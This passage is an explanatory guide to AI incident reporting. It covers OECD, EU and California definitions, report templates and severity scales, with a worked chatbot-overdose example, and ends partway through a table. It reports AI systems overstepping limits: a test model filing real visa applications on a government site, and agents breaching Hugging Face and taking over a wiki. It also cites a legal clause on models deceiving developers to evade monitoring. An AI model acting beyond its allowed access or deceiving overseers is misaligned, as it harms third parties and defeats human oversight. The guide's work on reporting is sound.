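# AI incident reports: contents, severity levels, timelines, root-cause analysis and sign-off

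## What an AI incident report is and which events call for one

An AI incident report is the written record of an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or nearly did. It covers what happened, how bad it was, when people noticed and stopped it, why it happened and what they changed afterwards. Companies write these reports for their own staff, and laws in the European Union and California require AI developers to send some reports to an authority. Researchers and volunteers also keep public databases of incidents. The practice is young, and a 2024 paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, still called "AI incident" an emerging term (Perset and Aranda, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*).

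In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed visa applications with the United States government. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model submitted the real form on the State Department's website instead. It did so 20 times in May and August, and every application was incomplete. The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

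Readers of a report on this episode will want to know whether anyone at Anthropic noticed the May applications before the August ones went in, why a model under test could reach a live government website, and whether an official somewhere spent a day sorting out false applications. They will also want to know what Anthropic has changed and whether anyone outside the testing team has checked the change. A prior question is whether this was an incident at all, since nobody seems to have come to harm.

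### Four documents that people confuse

People use "incident report" for at least four documents, which have different authors and different readers.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live incident log | The people handling the event | The same people, whoever relieves them, later the investigator | During the event, entry by entry |
| Internal post-incident report | An investigator or engineer, with the teams involved | Managers, engineers, whoever must approve it | Once the event is over |
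| Notification to an authority | The developer or provider | The regulator | By a legal deadline, often before anyone knows the cause |
| Public database entry | Volunteers, researchers and editors | Policymakers, researchers, journalists | After the event becomes public |

The live log is rough, and the people writing it leave their wrong guesses in. It becomes useful later, when someone investigates the incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes what an investigator needs: how users interacted with the system, what actions AI agents took, which permissions changed, and who in the organisation approved what. If nobody preserved this at the time, whoever writes the internal report has to work from memory.

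A notification can be very short. Under SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, the state's Office of Emergency Services asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public may also file one. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and outsiders will instead get a yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027.

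The EU AI Act imposes two separate incident-reporting duties. Its *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system (one whose use the Act ranks as risky, such as screening job applicants) to notify the national authority that polices products on the market, then investigate and correct the fault. An amending law has since postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 55, as act legal explain in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, covers general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". Their providers must keep records of any serious incident and notify the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit. The US federal government has begun setting up its own reporting channel. In October 2026, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately.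 It also put a defence official in charge of designing the process, as Hoefer recounts.

People who write database entries have rarely seen any of the other documents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined two databases that accept reports from anyone, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. In May 2024 the first held 657 incidents and the second held 905. Four named people had submitted about half of those in the AI Incident Database, and the leading sources were American and European news outlets. The OECD runs a third collection, the AI Incidents Monitor, to give policymakers evidence. It also draws on the press, so an event that no journalist hears of is likely to be missing from all three.

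### The definitions, and where they part

Later work borrows heavily from the OECD's definition. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of a listed kind. The list has four entries:

- "injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people";
- disruption of "the management and operation of critical infrastructure";
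- "violations of human rights", or a breach of laws that protect "fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights";
- "harm to property, communities or the environment".

Perset and Aranda define harm broadly, counting psychological harm as harm to health and a company's financial or reputational loss as harm to property. They call an event that has done no harm but "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" an AI hazard, and they include near misses in this category.

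The AI Incident Database uses a single definition for harms and near harms. Its editors accept "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment", provided that "an AI system is implicated". This includes events that did no damage and events that nobody has proved.

The EU AI Act contains no definition of an incident in general. Article 3(49) defines only the "serious incident", which is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" with one of four results. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reproduces the wording and adds that many of its terms are vague or undefined:

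- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health";
- in the case of infrastructure, "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation" of it;
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
- for things other than people, "serious harm to property or the environment".

The Act's list resembles the OECD's because the OECD used the draft Act as a model, but the texts differ in important ways. The Act refers to the management *or* operation of infrastructure, where the OECD's wording is management *and* operation. The Act's clause on rights also lacks the word "serious", which the OECD included in the matching clause of its definition of a serious AI incident. Read literally, the Act would make every breach of a fundamental-rights obligation reportable. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 narrows this to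 infringements that interfere with rights significantly and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

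- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), if this "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", a term the Act reserves for casualties in the dozens or damage in the billions;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- deception by the model, which must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside any test designed to provoke this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

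SB 53 contains two versions of this definition. The version above, in the Business and Professions Code, governs what developers must report. The version in the Labor Code helps determine which employees get whistleblower protection. It covers foundation models in general, and its clause on weights includes "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as death and injury. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft may therefore be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code but not one the developer has to report. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act, as amended, adopts California's definition.

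These texts differ mainly on whether harm must already have happened. The OECD's definition of an incident, the EU's definition of a serious incident and three of California's four clauses all require it. California's deception clause requires only an increased risk, and a close call is enough for the AI Incident Database.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found that the EU AI Act never uses the term "near miss". The term does appear three times in the Code of Practice, the rulebook that OpenAI and other makers of general-purpose models signed. In the Code, near misses affect when a company must reassess its own risks, so signatories have reason to track near misses that they need not report.

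A 2026 case involving OpenAI shows that the definitions can leave it unclear whether an incident must be reported. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under EU law but that future ones may not be.

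OpenAI also filed a serious incident report with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis finds this event hard to fit into Article 3(49) because nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. Yet the company had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems" when Euractiv published *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* in September 2026. That pattern would have been hard to predict from the text of the Act. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report.

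### A near miss, a repeated fault and a slow harm

The visa applications look like a near miss, which the OECD would class as a hazard and the AI Incident Database as an incident. They would not be a serious incident in the EU, or a critical safety incident in California unless the model was deceiving its developer, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that it was. But if State Department staff spent paid hours on the false applications, the department suffered a small financial loss, and the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property. The near miss would then be a very minor incident. The classification depends heavily on how hard the report's author looked for harm, which is a good reason for the report to state what its author checked.

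Suppose a fault makes a chatbot recommend the wrong dose of a common medicine in 4,000 conversations before anyone notices. Most users ignore the advice, but forty feel ill for a day. Under the OECD's wording, this can be one incident because a "series of events" qualifies. Perset and Aranda chose that phrase so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. The EU's wording is narrower because it refers to "a person's health", in the singular, and forty mild illnesses do not obviously amount to serious harm to any one person.

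How incidents are counted could matter even more in California. The casualties or damage that make a risk catastrophic must arise "from a single incident", and the casualty threshold is more than 50 people. If a frontier model seriously injured 60 people in 60 separate sessions, through a kind of conduct that the statute lists, a lawyer could describe this as one incident above the threshold or 60 below it. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. The most workable approach is probably to file one report per defect and include the number of conversations and injured people. Even this fails when many companies have built the same model into their products, because each company sees only a handful of complaints and perhaps only the model's provider can connect them.

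Some harms have no clear beginning. A system that ranks job applicants might mark older people down slightly more each month as its data change, and an auditor might find the pattern only after a year. The incident might have begun when the developer chose the training data, when the employer switched the system on, when the first older applicant lost an interview, or when the gap became too large to be chance. The OECD's term "circumstance" fits such a case, but the AIAAIC Repository's definition does not, because it requires a "sudden" event. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the EU's draft guidance gives misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of malfunctions, so it would at least treat the drift as a malfunction.

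An incident's end is no easier to date than its start. The Commission's reporting template includes an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean the day the provider repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. In the hiring case, those days may be months apart because rejected applicants stay rejected after the repair. The report's author can give a range and mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

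### How the purpose decides the contents

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the aims of Article 73 as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. It is hard for one form to serve all four. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes many proposals whose design choices and policy goals differ or even conflict. Many arguments about what a template should include come from disagreement about what the report is for.

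Speed matters most when a report is used to respond to an incident. Staff who discover that a model is filing visa applications need to know which model it is, whether it is still running and how to cut its access to the web. They can leave the cause blank in the initial report, which Article 73 of the EU AI Act lets providers submit incomplete and finish later.

A report meant for accountability has to establish who knew what and when, and why the company thinks the event does or does not meet the legal definition. It also needs intact evidence, which can conflict with fixing the problem quickly. Patching the model may be the fastest remedy, but until a provider has told the authorities, the EU AI Act bars it from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Switching a feature off is usually safe, but a hasty retraining might not be.

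A report written for learning needs the most detail, including embarrassing details such as a test environment that had a route to the live internet or a warning that someone dismissed. Writers leave these out if they expect a regulator to read the report as a confession. The EU's Code of Practice includes a clause, which Hennis quotes, that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The clause is meant to remove that fear, but it may not reassure a company's lawyers.

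Statistics depend on consistent reporting, and a rich narrative adds little to them. Every author needs to use the same categories and the same unit, so that the 4,000 wrong doses are not counted as one incident in one database and 4,000 in another. Agarwal and Nene found only six data fields that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository had in common. California may have the same problem with its yearly summaries. The statute requires only free text from developers, apart from the date and the question about internal use, and somebody will have to sort that text into categories before anyone can count much.

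## What a report contains, field by field

Several bodies have published templates that require more than the free text California accepts. The requirements, and who must meet them, vary a good deal between templates.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act*, a September 2025 draft for providers of high-risk systems, has five sections: administrative details, the AI system, the incident, the provider's own analysis, and general comments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025, and that template has been adopted. For high-risk systems, Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*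 told clients to expect final guidance that would apply from 2 August 2026. No final version of the high-risk template could be found as of early December 2026, perhaps because the EU had postponed many of the high-risk obligations.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's list of 29 criteria, selected from 88 candidates in four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal for product recalls. Ten of the 29 appear in at least three of the four sources. The other 19 cover things the ten missed, such as training data and the submitter's identity. In 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposed a set of components for a mandatory reporting regime, drawing on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity.

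Sidhu and colleagues published the newest template in July 2026, based on five principles. Reports should be iterative, each with a label (initial, follow-up or final) and a number linking it to the others. They should be pragmatic, initially requiring only what a reporter can reasonably know. They should be "epistemically transparent", which means the reporter marks entries as known, estimated or unknown. Questions should be unambiguous. Reports should also be analysable, in a format that a computer can read and that researchers can later sort into finer categories.

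Two public bodies wrote forms for organisations that use AI, regardless of who built it. The *AI Incident Reporting Form* from India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, is an "indicative sample" about a page long. The *AI Incident Response Plan Form* from the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics is longer and includes a check against the state's law on personal data held by government.

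| Template | Who fills it in | The system | The harm | The cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, high-risk draft | Provider, deployer or representative | Registration ID, model, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | Eight tick boxes; estimated number of users affected | "Likely causality" at first, root causes in the final report |
| Commission's general-purpose template, as act legal describe it | Provider of the model | The model, and evidence of its involvement | Resulting harm and the group affected | Chain of events at first; later a root-cause analysis with inputs and outputs |
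| OECD, 29 criteria (Perset and colleagues) | Anyone | Name, version, task and autonomy level, all optional | Severity and harm type, both compulsory | Compulsory choice from a list, with room for text |
| CSET | Organisations under a reporting duty; adaptable for the public | Technical data, including model cards and datasheets | Type and severity, whether it can be remedied, how often it occurs | Detailed categories from the start |
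| Sidhu and colleagues | Developer, deployer, user or third party | Name and version compulsory; autonomy, tools and safeguards optional | Users and non-users counted separately | Suspected factors, with "unknown" allowed |
| Reserve Bank of India | Financial firm using AI | Model and vendor | Internal or external; low, moderate or high | Suspected cause, briefly |
| Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics | Public body using AI | Name, vendor and version | Number of people, personal data involved, duration | Primary cause, contributing factors, why controls failed |

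The European Commission (2025) wrote in its draft guidance that incident monitoring under the Act "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible", but the two forms have less in common than this suggests. The OECD's criteria cover how independently a system acted and whether several systems interacted, and the Commission's draft has no field for either. It does have fields for a lot number, a firmware version and the date of "manufacturer awareness", although the Act uses the word "provider". The Commission seems to have started from a form for physical products.

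### Which report this is, and who is writing

Suppose the chatbot with the wrong doses belongs to a pharmacy chain. For sixteen days in May, it tells customers to take a hay-fever tablet, cetirizine 10 mg, twice a day, although the dose on the leaflet in the box is once a day. The chain built the chatbot on another company's model, so it is the deployer, and it now has to write a report.

The opening block identifies the report itself: an incident number, the date, and whether this is the first version, an update or the last. Figures change between versions, so a reader must be able to tell which ones still hold. "Chatbot issue, final report" is a poor entry. A good one would be:

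> Follow-up report 2 on incident 2026-031, dated 24 May 2026, replaces report 1 of 21 May. The number of conversations has risen from about 900 to about 4,000 because we have now searched the mobile app's logs as well as the website's.

The Commission's high-risk draft offers five report types. One is a final report on an incident that turned out not to be reportable, with a box for the reasoning, so a provider can file early without conceding that the incident is reportable. The general-purpose template has no field for the report type, which act legal object to because the Code of Practice requires an initial report, intermediate ones and a final one. The Code also lets a provider cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest, which would suit the pharmacy's 4,000 conversations. Providers must keep the documentation for at least five years.

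This block also lists any other authorities that already know about the incident. If the chatbot had leaked customers' prescriptions as well, the chain would also have to report it under data-protection law. Without this list, two regulators could spend weeks investigating the same event separately.

The next field gives the reporter's name, role, contact details and relation to the event. An authority needs someone to telephone, and it needs to judge what that person could have seen. On the OECD's form, the submitter chooses among descriptions such as working for the organisation behind the system, using the system, or belonging to the people it affected. The Commission's draft separates the organisation that submits the report from the "initial reporter". In the pharmacy's case, it would help an investigator to know that the head of digital services is filing the report from colleagues'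 notes, and that a pharmacist in one branch raised the alarm after two customers complained of drowsiness. An entry with only "Customer Services" would be useless to the investigator.

Because outsiders are often the first to notice an incident, signatories to the Code monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

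### The system and its configuration

This block differs most from its equivalent in a report on ordinary software. With most programs, an engineer can reproduce a fault from the version number and the input. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and much of its behaviour depends on settings that change while the version number stays the same.

The model version comes first, and it has to be exact. The Reserve Bank of India's form gives "GPT" and "Llama" as example entries for the model field, but each name covers a family of models released over several years. The prompt comes next, and it includes the deployer's standing instructions to the model, the user's question and any documents the software supplied with them. The author should also list the tools the model could use, such as a search engine or a web browser, and its permissions, meaning the accounts,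 files and sites those tools could reach.

The last item is the system's autonomy. The OECD's form has four levels: the system only supports a human decision, it needs a person's approval for each action, it acts under a person's supervision, or it acts with no human involved.

In the visa case, the model version alone would explain little. A reader would also need to know which websites the model could reach and whether anyone had to approve a submission before it went out.

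The published templates cover these items unevenly. Sidhu and colleagues provide one box for autonomy and connections to outside tools, another for known limitations and safeguards, and a set of fields to repeat for each system involved. Even their template has no separate field for permissions. The OECD's "usage rights" are licence terms, not access permissions. The high-risk draft and the two government forms have no field for prompts, tools, permissions or autonomy, so an author who wants to include them must put them in the general description. The Code calls for the inputs behind a harmful output, but only as part of the root-cause analysis, which a provider may leave out of the initial report.

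For the pharmacy, "AI chatbot (GPT)" would satisfy at least one of the forms. This would be more useful:

> The incident involved Medicines Assistant 2.3 on our website and app. Annex A gives the exact model identifier. The assistant was running revision 41 of its standing instructions, which has been live since 4 May and is reproduced in full in annex B. Its only tool was a read-only search of our leaflet library, and it had no access to customer records or orders. Replies reached customers without human review. On 20 May we asked the same question 50 times and got the wrong dose 31 times.

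The last sentence of that entry serves the same purpose as the OECD's optional field for steps to reproduce the incident. It gives a rate because the fault is intermittent, so a single failed attempt to reproduce it would prove very little. Engineers can also compare that rate with the rate after the repair.

The facts a report needs may be gone before anyone starts writing it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code warns that the relevant information "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company realises that it has a serious incident. GovAI want lawmakers to specify which data developers must preserve. They also want more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, anyone reporting from outside would probably have had to leave the model's name blank for the five days before OpenAI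 came forward.

### What happened, and to whom

The factual description should record, in order, what the system did and what it should have done, without saying why. Sidhu and colleagues instruct reporters to describe observable behaviour and "avoid causal explanations". Theories about the cause change over the following weeks, and a description that leaves them out can stay the same in every later version of the report. The Reserve Bank of India's form divides the description into three simple questions: "What was the model expected to do? What happened instead? How was it detected?"

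A hurried author might write that "the chatbot hallucinated due to a prompt error and some users briefly received inaccurate information". Nearly every word of that is a problem. "Hallucinated" and "prompt error" are guesses about the cause, "briefly" covers sixteen days, and "inaccurate information" could mean the wrong opening hours. Compare:

> From 4 to 20 May the assistant told customers who asked about cetirizine 10 mg tablets to take one tablet twice a day. The dose in the manufacturer's leaflet is one tablet once a day. A pharmacist noticed the error on 19 May, when two customers with the same complaint showed her their conversations with the assistant on their phones.

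The account of harm needs numbers, an explanation of how the author arrived at them, and coverage of everyone harmed, whether or not they used the system. The Commission's high-risk draft has a field for the "estimated number of users affected", which Sidhu and colleagues criticise as narrow. The people harmed are often not users. If an employer ranks applicants with a biased program, the user is the employer, so an author who reads the field literally could enter "1" when 3,000 people lost their chance of an interview. The same problem can arise at the pharmacy, where a mother may ask the question and her son may take the tablets. Sidhu and colleagues count users and non-users separately. The OECD's form lists groups, such as children, workers and trade unions, and has optional fields for deaths, injuries, economic losses and compensation.

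"Minimal customer impact" is the kind of entry a press office likes. A good entry keeps apart what the pharmacy knows and what it has worked out:

> We estimate from a keyword search that about 4,000 conversations contained the wrong dose. 40 people told us they felt drowsy or unwell for a day. By 22 May, no one had reported hospital treatment to our helpline or branches. We do not know how many people took the double dose and never contacted us, or how many were children.

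The author would then assign a severity level, which some forms require here and which ought to follow from these figures.

### Suspected causes, actions and open questions

When the pharmacy files its first report, it has a suspicion about the cause and no proof. The entry should give the suspicion, the evidence for it and any rival explanation. "Human error" is a favourite poor entry because it is nearly always true of something. The pharmacy might write instead:

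> The suspected cause is revision 41 of our instructions, which told the assistant to summarise each leaflet in one sentence. It went live on 4 May, and we have found no wrong dose in April's logs. We have not yet tested revision 40 under the same conditions. The model's provider may also have changed the model that week; we asked on 21 May and are waiting for an answer.

Unlike most of the others, Virginia's form has a field for why existing controls did not prevent the incident. For the pharmacy, this might be the most revealing field. Somebody approved revision 41, and if a pharmacist had read twenty sample answers beforehand, they would probably have noticed the wrong dose.

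The account of actions taken should state what the pharmacy did, when it did it and whether it worked. "The issue has been fixed" leaves out all of this. Virginia's form separates containment, notifications, investigation and remediation, and adds a timeline of all actions. These divisions are worth copying because companies tend to describe the technical repair at length and forget the people who received bad advice. The pharmacy should say that it switched off medicines questions at 14:10 on 20 May, that it wrote the next day to the 2,600 customers whose addresses it had, and that it cannot reach the rest. Dated entries also let an authority check whether a provider altered the system before reporting the incident, which the EU AI Act restricts.

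The high-risk draft also requires the provider to say whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate. A provider that hasn't reviewed it must explain why. The Code adds a field where the provider may recommend actions for the AI Office or a national authority to take. If the pharmacy suspected the underlying model, the model's provider could use that field to ask for a warning to every other company that uses the model to give medical advice.

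Most forms give little room to open questions, and the Reserve Bank of India's form offers only a choice between "ongoing" and "resolved". The Commission's draft is better because it has a box for further investigations the provider plans and a date for the next report. An empty box would suggest that the pharmacy had stopped looking. It could instead write that it does not know whether other hay-fever medicines show the same fault, that its chief pharmacist is testing the twelve most popular ones, and that the results will be in the report due on 5 June.

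The Code has one more item, which covers patterns the provider has noticed while monitoring its model that may be connected to the incident, including data on near misses. A provider with three earlier complaints about doses would have to mention them there.

### Tick boxes or free text

Perset and colleagues favour predefined answers because they make reports consistent and easy to compare. For the core of the report, the Commission's high-risk draft instead uses one free-text box for what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

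Tick boxes go out of date, though. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme based on the technology of a decade ago, before the transformer design that underlies today's language models. Their own template may already have this problem. Its list of intended uses includes facial recognition and content generation but has no entry for an agent that operates a computer, so the model that applied for visas would probably fall under "other" too.

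The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. By the OECD's count, one scheme has 70 criteria and another has 18. Volunteers have not applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

The person who selects the primary cause also often works for the company responsible. Virginia's form suggests five primary causes: human error, system failure, policy violation, vendor issue and security breach. The pharmacy could choose "human error", "system failure" or "vendor issue" without lying, and its lawyers would prefer one of them. Statistics compiled from many such reports would show what companies prefer to blame.

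It seems better to let reporters describe the incident in their own words and have someone else categorise it. This is roughly what Sidhu and colleagues mean by their "analysable" principle, and researchers could apply new categories when the old ones are no longer useful. An authority then has to pay people to read the reports, and readers who weren't there will misjudge some cases. Boxes still suit plain facts such as the type of report, the country and whether anyone died. For the narrative, the Reserve Bank of India's three short questions probably elicit more information than a blank page or a list of forty options.

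### How much cause to demand at first

The Commission's plan to leave root causes to the final report follows a pattern already used for software. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer sends an early warning, then general information with an initial assessment, and later a final report, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

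Under the Code, the chain of events that led to the incident goes in the initial report, and the root-cause analysis comes afterwards. This split is awkward because it is hard to say which events "led to" an incident without some theory of the cause. The pharmacy would include revision 41 in its chain only because it already suspects it.

The OECD and CSET want more detail from the outset. The OECD's form requires reporters to say how the AI system relates to the incident, with choices including direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, human error, and "overreliance and intentional misuse". There is no "unknown" option, so a reporter who doesn't yet know would have to type that under "other". Sidhu and colleagues also require suspected factors, but they include a box for "unknown".

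One reason to ask for the suspected cause early is that thousands of companies may be running the same model. If the pharmacy suspects a change at the provider, an authority can start asking the others that afternoon. The risk is that companies hold to their first guess. Once a company has told a regulator that its own instructions were to blame, its engineers have less reason to examine the model, and finding a fault there would mean an embarrassing retraction. An early suspicion is worth having if the form also requires the reporter to state the evidence for it and what nobody has tested yet. Even with a good form, some evidence will be out of the reporter's reach, and CSET proposes an independent investigative agency to collect it.

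### Which fields to make compulsory

The OECD makes seven of its 29 criteria compulsory: a title, a description, the system's relation to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisation behind it are optional, so a reporter can complete the form without saying which AI system did the harm or when. This makes sense because the OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and a person who has suffered harm may not know what software was involved. The requirement for supporting material is odder, because an applicant rejected by a hidden program may have only a short email to attach.

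Sidhu and colleagues also invite reports from users and third parties, but their form requires the model's name and version. Reporters can mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, but not these two fields, so a customer of the pharmacy, who would not know them, could not complete the form honestly. The form also requires the reporter's surname, which will put off employees who fear for their jobs.

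Sidhu and colleagues suggest making some hard questions optional or leaving them for a later report, such as how many users were harmed and whether anyone can remedy the harm. But if the pharmacy leaves out the number of children affected, the reader cannot tell whether the number is zero, whether nobody checked, or whether the pharmacy chose to withhold it. The Code handles this better because, as act legal explain, a provider that lacks information for its initial report has to record that it is missing. The simplest rule would make every important field compulsory and accept "unknown" as an answer. A lazy company could then write "unknown" throughout, so it should also have to state what it has checked and when it expects to know more.

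One list of compulsory fields cannot suit everybody, because each party knows different things. The model's provider knows whether the model changed in May, the pharmacy knows its own instructions and which tools it connected, and only the customer knows how many tablets she took. Perset and colleagues allow for this. They expect authorities to make further criteria compulsory where the setting calls for it, and they suggest asking people with privileged access for more about causes and remedies. Each party could fill in the fields it can vouch for, under a shared incident number. At present the customer would have no way of learning that number, and the provider might first hear of the incident from a journalist.

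## How severity levels are set

A severity level is a ranked class, such as red or orange, that an organisation gives an incident so that staff know how fast to respond and whom to tell. The pharmacy knows of about 4,000 conversations containing the wrong dose and 40 people who felt unwell. Someone on duty has to use those figures to decide whether to phone the head of legal tonight.

Severity is how bad the harm is, while urgency is how much worse it gets if people wait. A hiring system that marks older applicants down a little more each month may do severe harm, but responding an hour later changes almost nothing. A chatbot that tells customers to take double the dose of a mild hay-fever tablet does little harm to each of them, yet someone should switch it off within minutes. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes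 the two, treating the speed at which an incident spreads as a matter of urgency, which cannot determine on its own whether other countries need to act.

Likelihood matters less when setting an incident's severity than in ordinary risk assessment, because the incident has already happened. It still matters when considering what else the fault could have done. The research group MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among five severity levels for each of 24 AI risks, based on how likely they thought each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030.

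Legislatures define legal categories for their own purposes, and an incident either falls into one or does not. For example, most developers would put the theft of a model's weights in their highest severity level, but California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

### A four-level matrix

*Incident Response*, a page from an online guide to running AI projects, has a typical internal severity matrix. The guardian in the third column decides, among other things, whether a system may restart.

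| Level | What qualifies | Who takes part | Respond within | Tell stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Critical safety or compliance violation; possible legal liability | Chief AI officer, legal, guardian | 15 minutes | Immediately |
| Orange | Significant disruption; people affected; risk to reputation | Technical lead, AI project manager, guardian | 1 hour | Within 4 hours |
| Yellow | Limited degradation, no direct harm | Technical lead, AI project manager | 4 hours | Within 24 hours |
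| Green | Minimal deviation, no direct impact | Technical lead | 24 hours | At the next status update |

Under the guide, bias and security incidents typically start at orange or red, performance losses are usually yellow or orange, and outages can be anything from yellow to red. Only orange and red incidents require a root-cause analysis, so a team that chooses yellow does not have to do one.

The matrix is easy to remember at three in the morning, which matters. But it has no numbers, and its top two levels overlap. The pharmacy's incident is orange because it affected customers, and also red because a customer who took a double dose might sue. Nearly any harm to a customer carries some legal liability, so a cautious engineer following this wording would call almost everything red, including events that a tired engineer would probably call orange.

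### Combining the dimensions

Most scales use some of these dimensions: the kind of harm, the number of people affected, how long it lasted, whether it is reversible, and what harm the fault could have caused. Suppose the pharmacy scores each from 1 to 4.

| Dimension | The pharmacy's incident | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Drowsiness for a day | 2 |
| Number affected | About 4,000 conversations, 40 complaints | 3 |
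| Duration | Sixteen days | 3 |
| Reversibility | Everyone who complained has recovered | 1 |
| Potential harm | The same instruction shortened every leaflet, including the one for paracetamol, where a double dose can damage the liver | 4 |

One common rule is to use the score of the worst dimension. Here that is a 4, so the incident is red, and the chief AI officer and the lawyers are on the phone within 15 minutes. Another rule is to add up the points, which here total 13 out of 20. If 5 to 8 is green, 9 to 12 yellow, 13 to 16 orange and 17 to 20 red, the same incident is orange, and the matrix includes neither the chief AI officer nor the lawyers. A total of 13 is the lowest orange score, so an author who counted the 40 complaints instead of the 4,000 conversations might score the number affected as 2 and arrive at yellow.

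A worse problem with points is that they can put a death in the same band as forty cases of drowsiness. Suppose a chatbot tells one person, once, to take a fatal dose. The kind of harm, its reversibility and its potential each score 4, while the number affected and the duration each score 1, for a total of 14. Adding points also counts some facts twice, because an incident that lasts longer usually affects more people. Gomez and colleagues considered making duration and the number affected separate criteria, but folded both into severity.

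The worst-dimension rule, by contrast, can rate incidents too severely. Almost any incident could have been worse, so if report writers score potential harm liberally, every incident is rated red and the level no longer separates serious incidents from minor ones. The pharmacy could limit this by counting only harm that the same fault could have caused without a second failure. Potential harm from the paracetamol leaflet would still count, because revision 41 applied to every leaflet.

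With a decision tree, responders answer questions in a fixed order and stop at the first decisive answer. The pharmacy might ask whether anyone has died or gone to hospital, then whether the fault could still put someone there, and then how many people it has affected. A tree is quick, and mild answers to other questions can't offset a death. Its weakness is that whoever chose the order of the questions has already decided how hard cases will be rated. For the first hour of an incident, a short tree or the worst-dimension rule seems safer than points, because the usual error is to rate the incident too high and make an unnecessary phone call.

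### Scales with a column for each kind of harm

"Kind of harm" is a crude dimension because different harms, such as a leaked diary and a broken leg, have no common unit. The severity scale used with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, therefore gives each kind of harm its own column. MIT FutureTech lists ten kinds: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy.

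| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or limited restrictions | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
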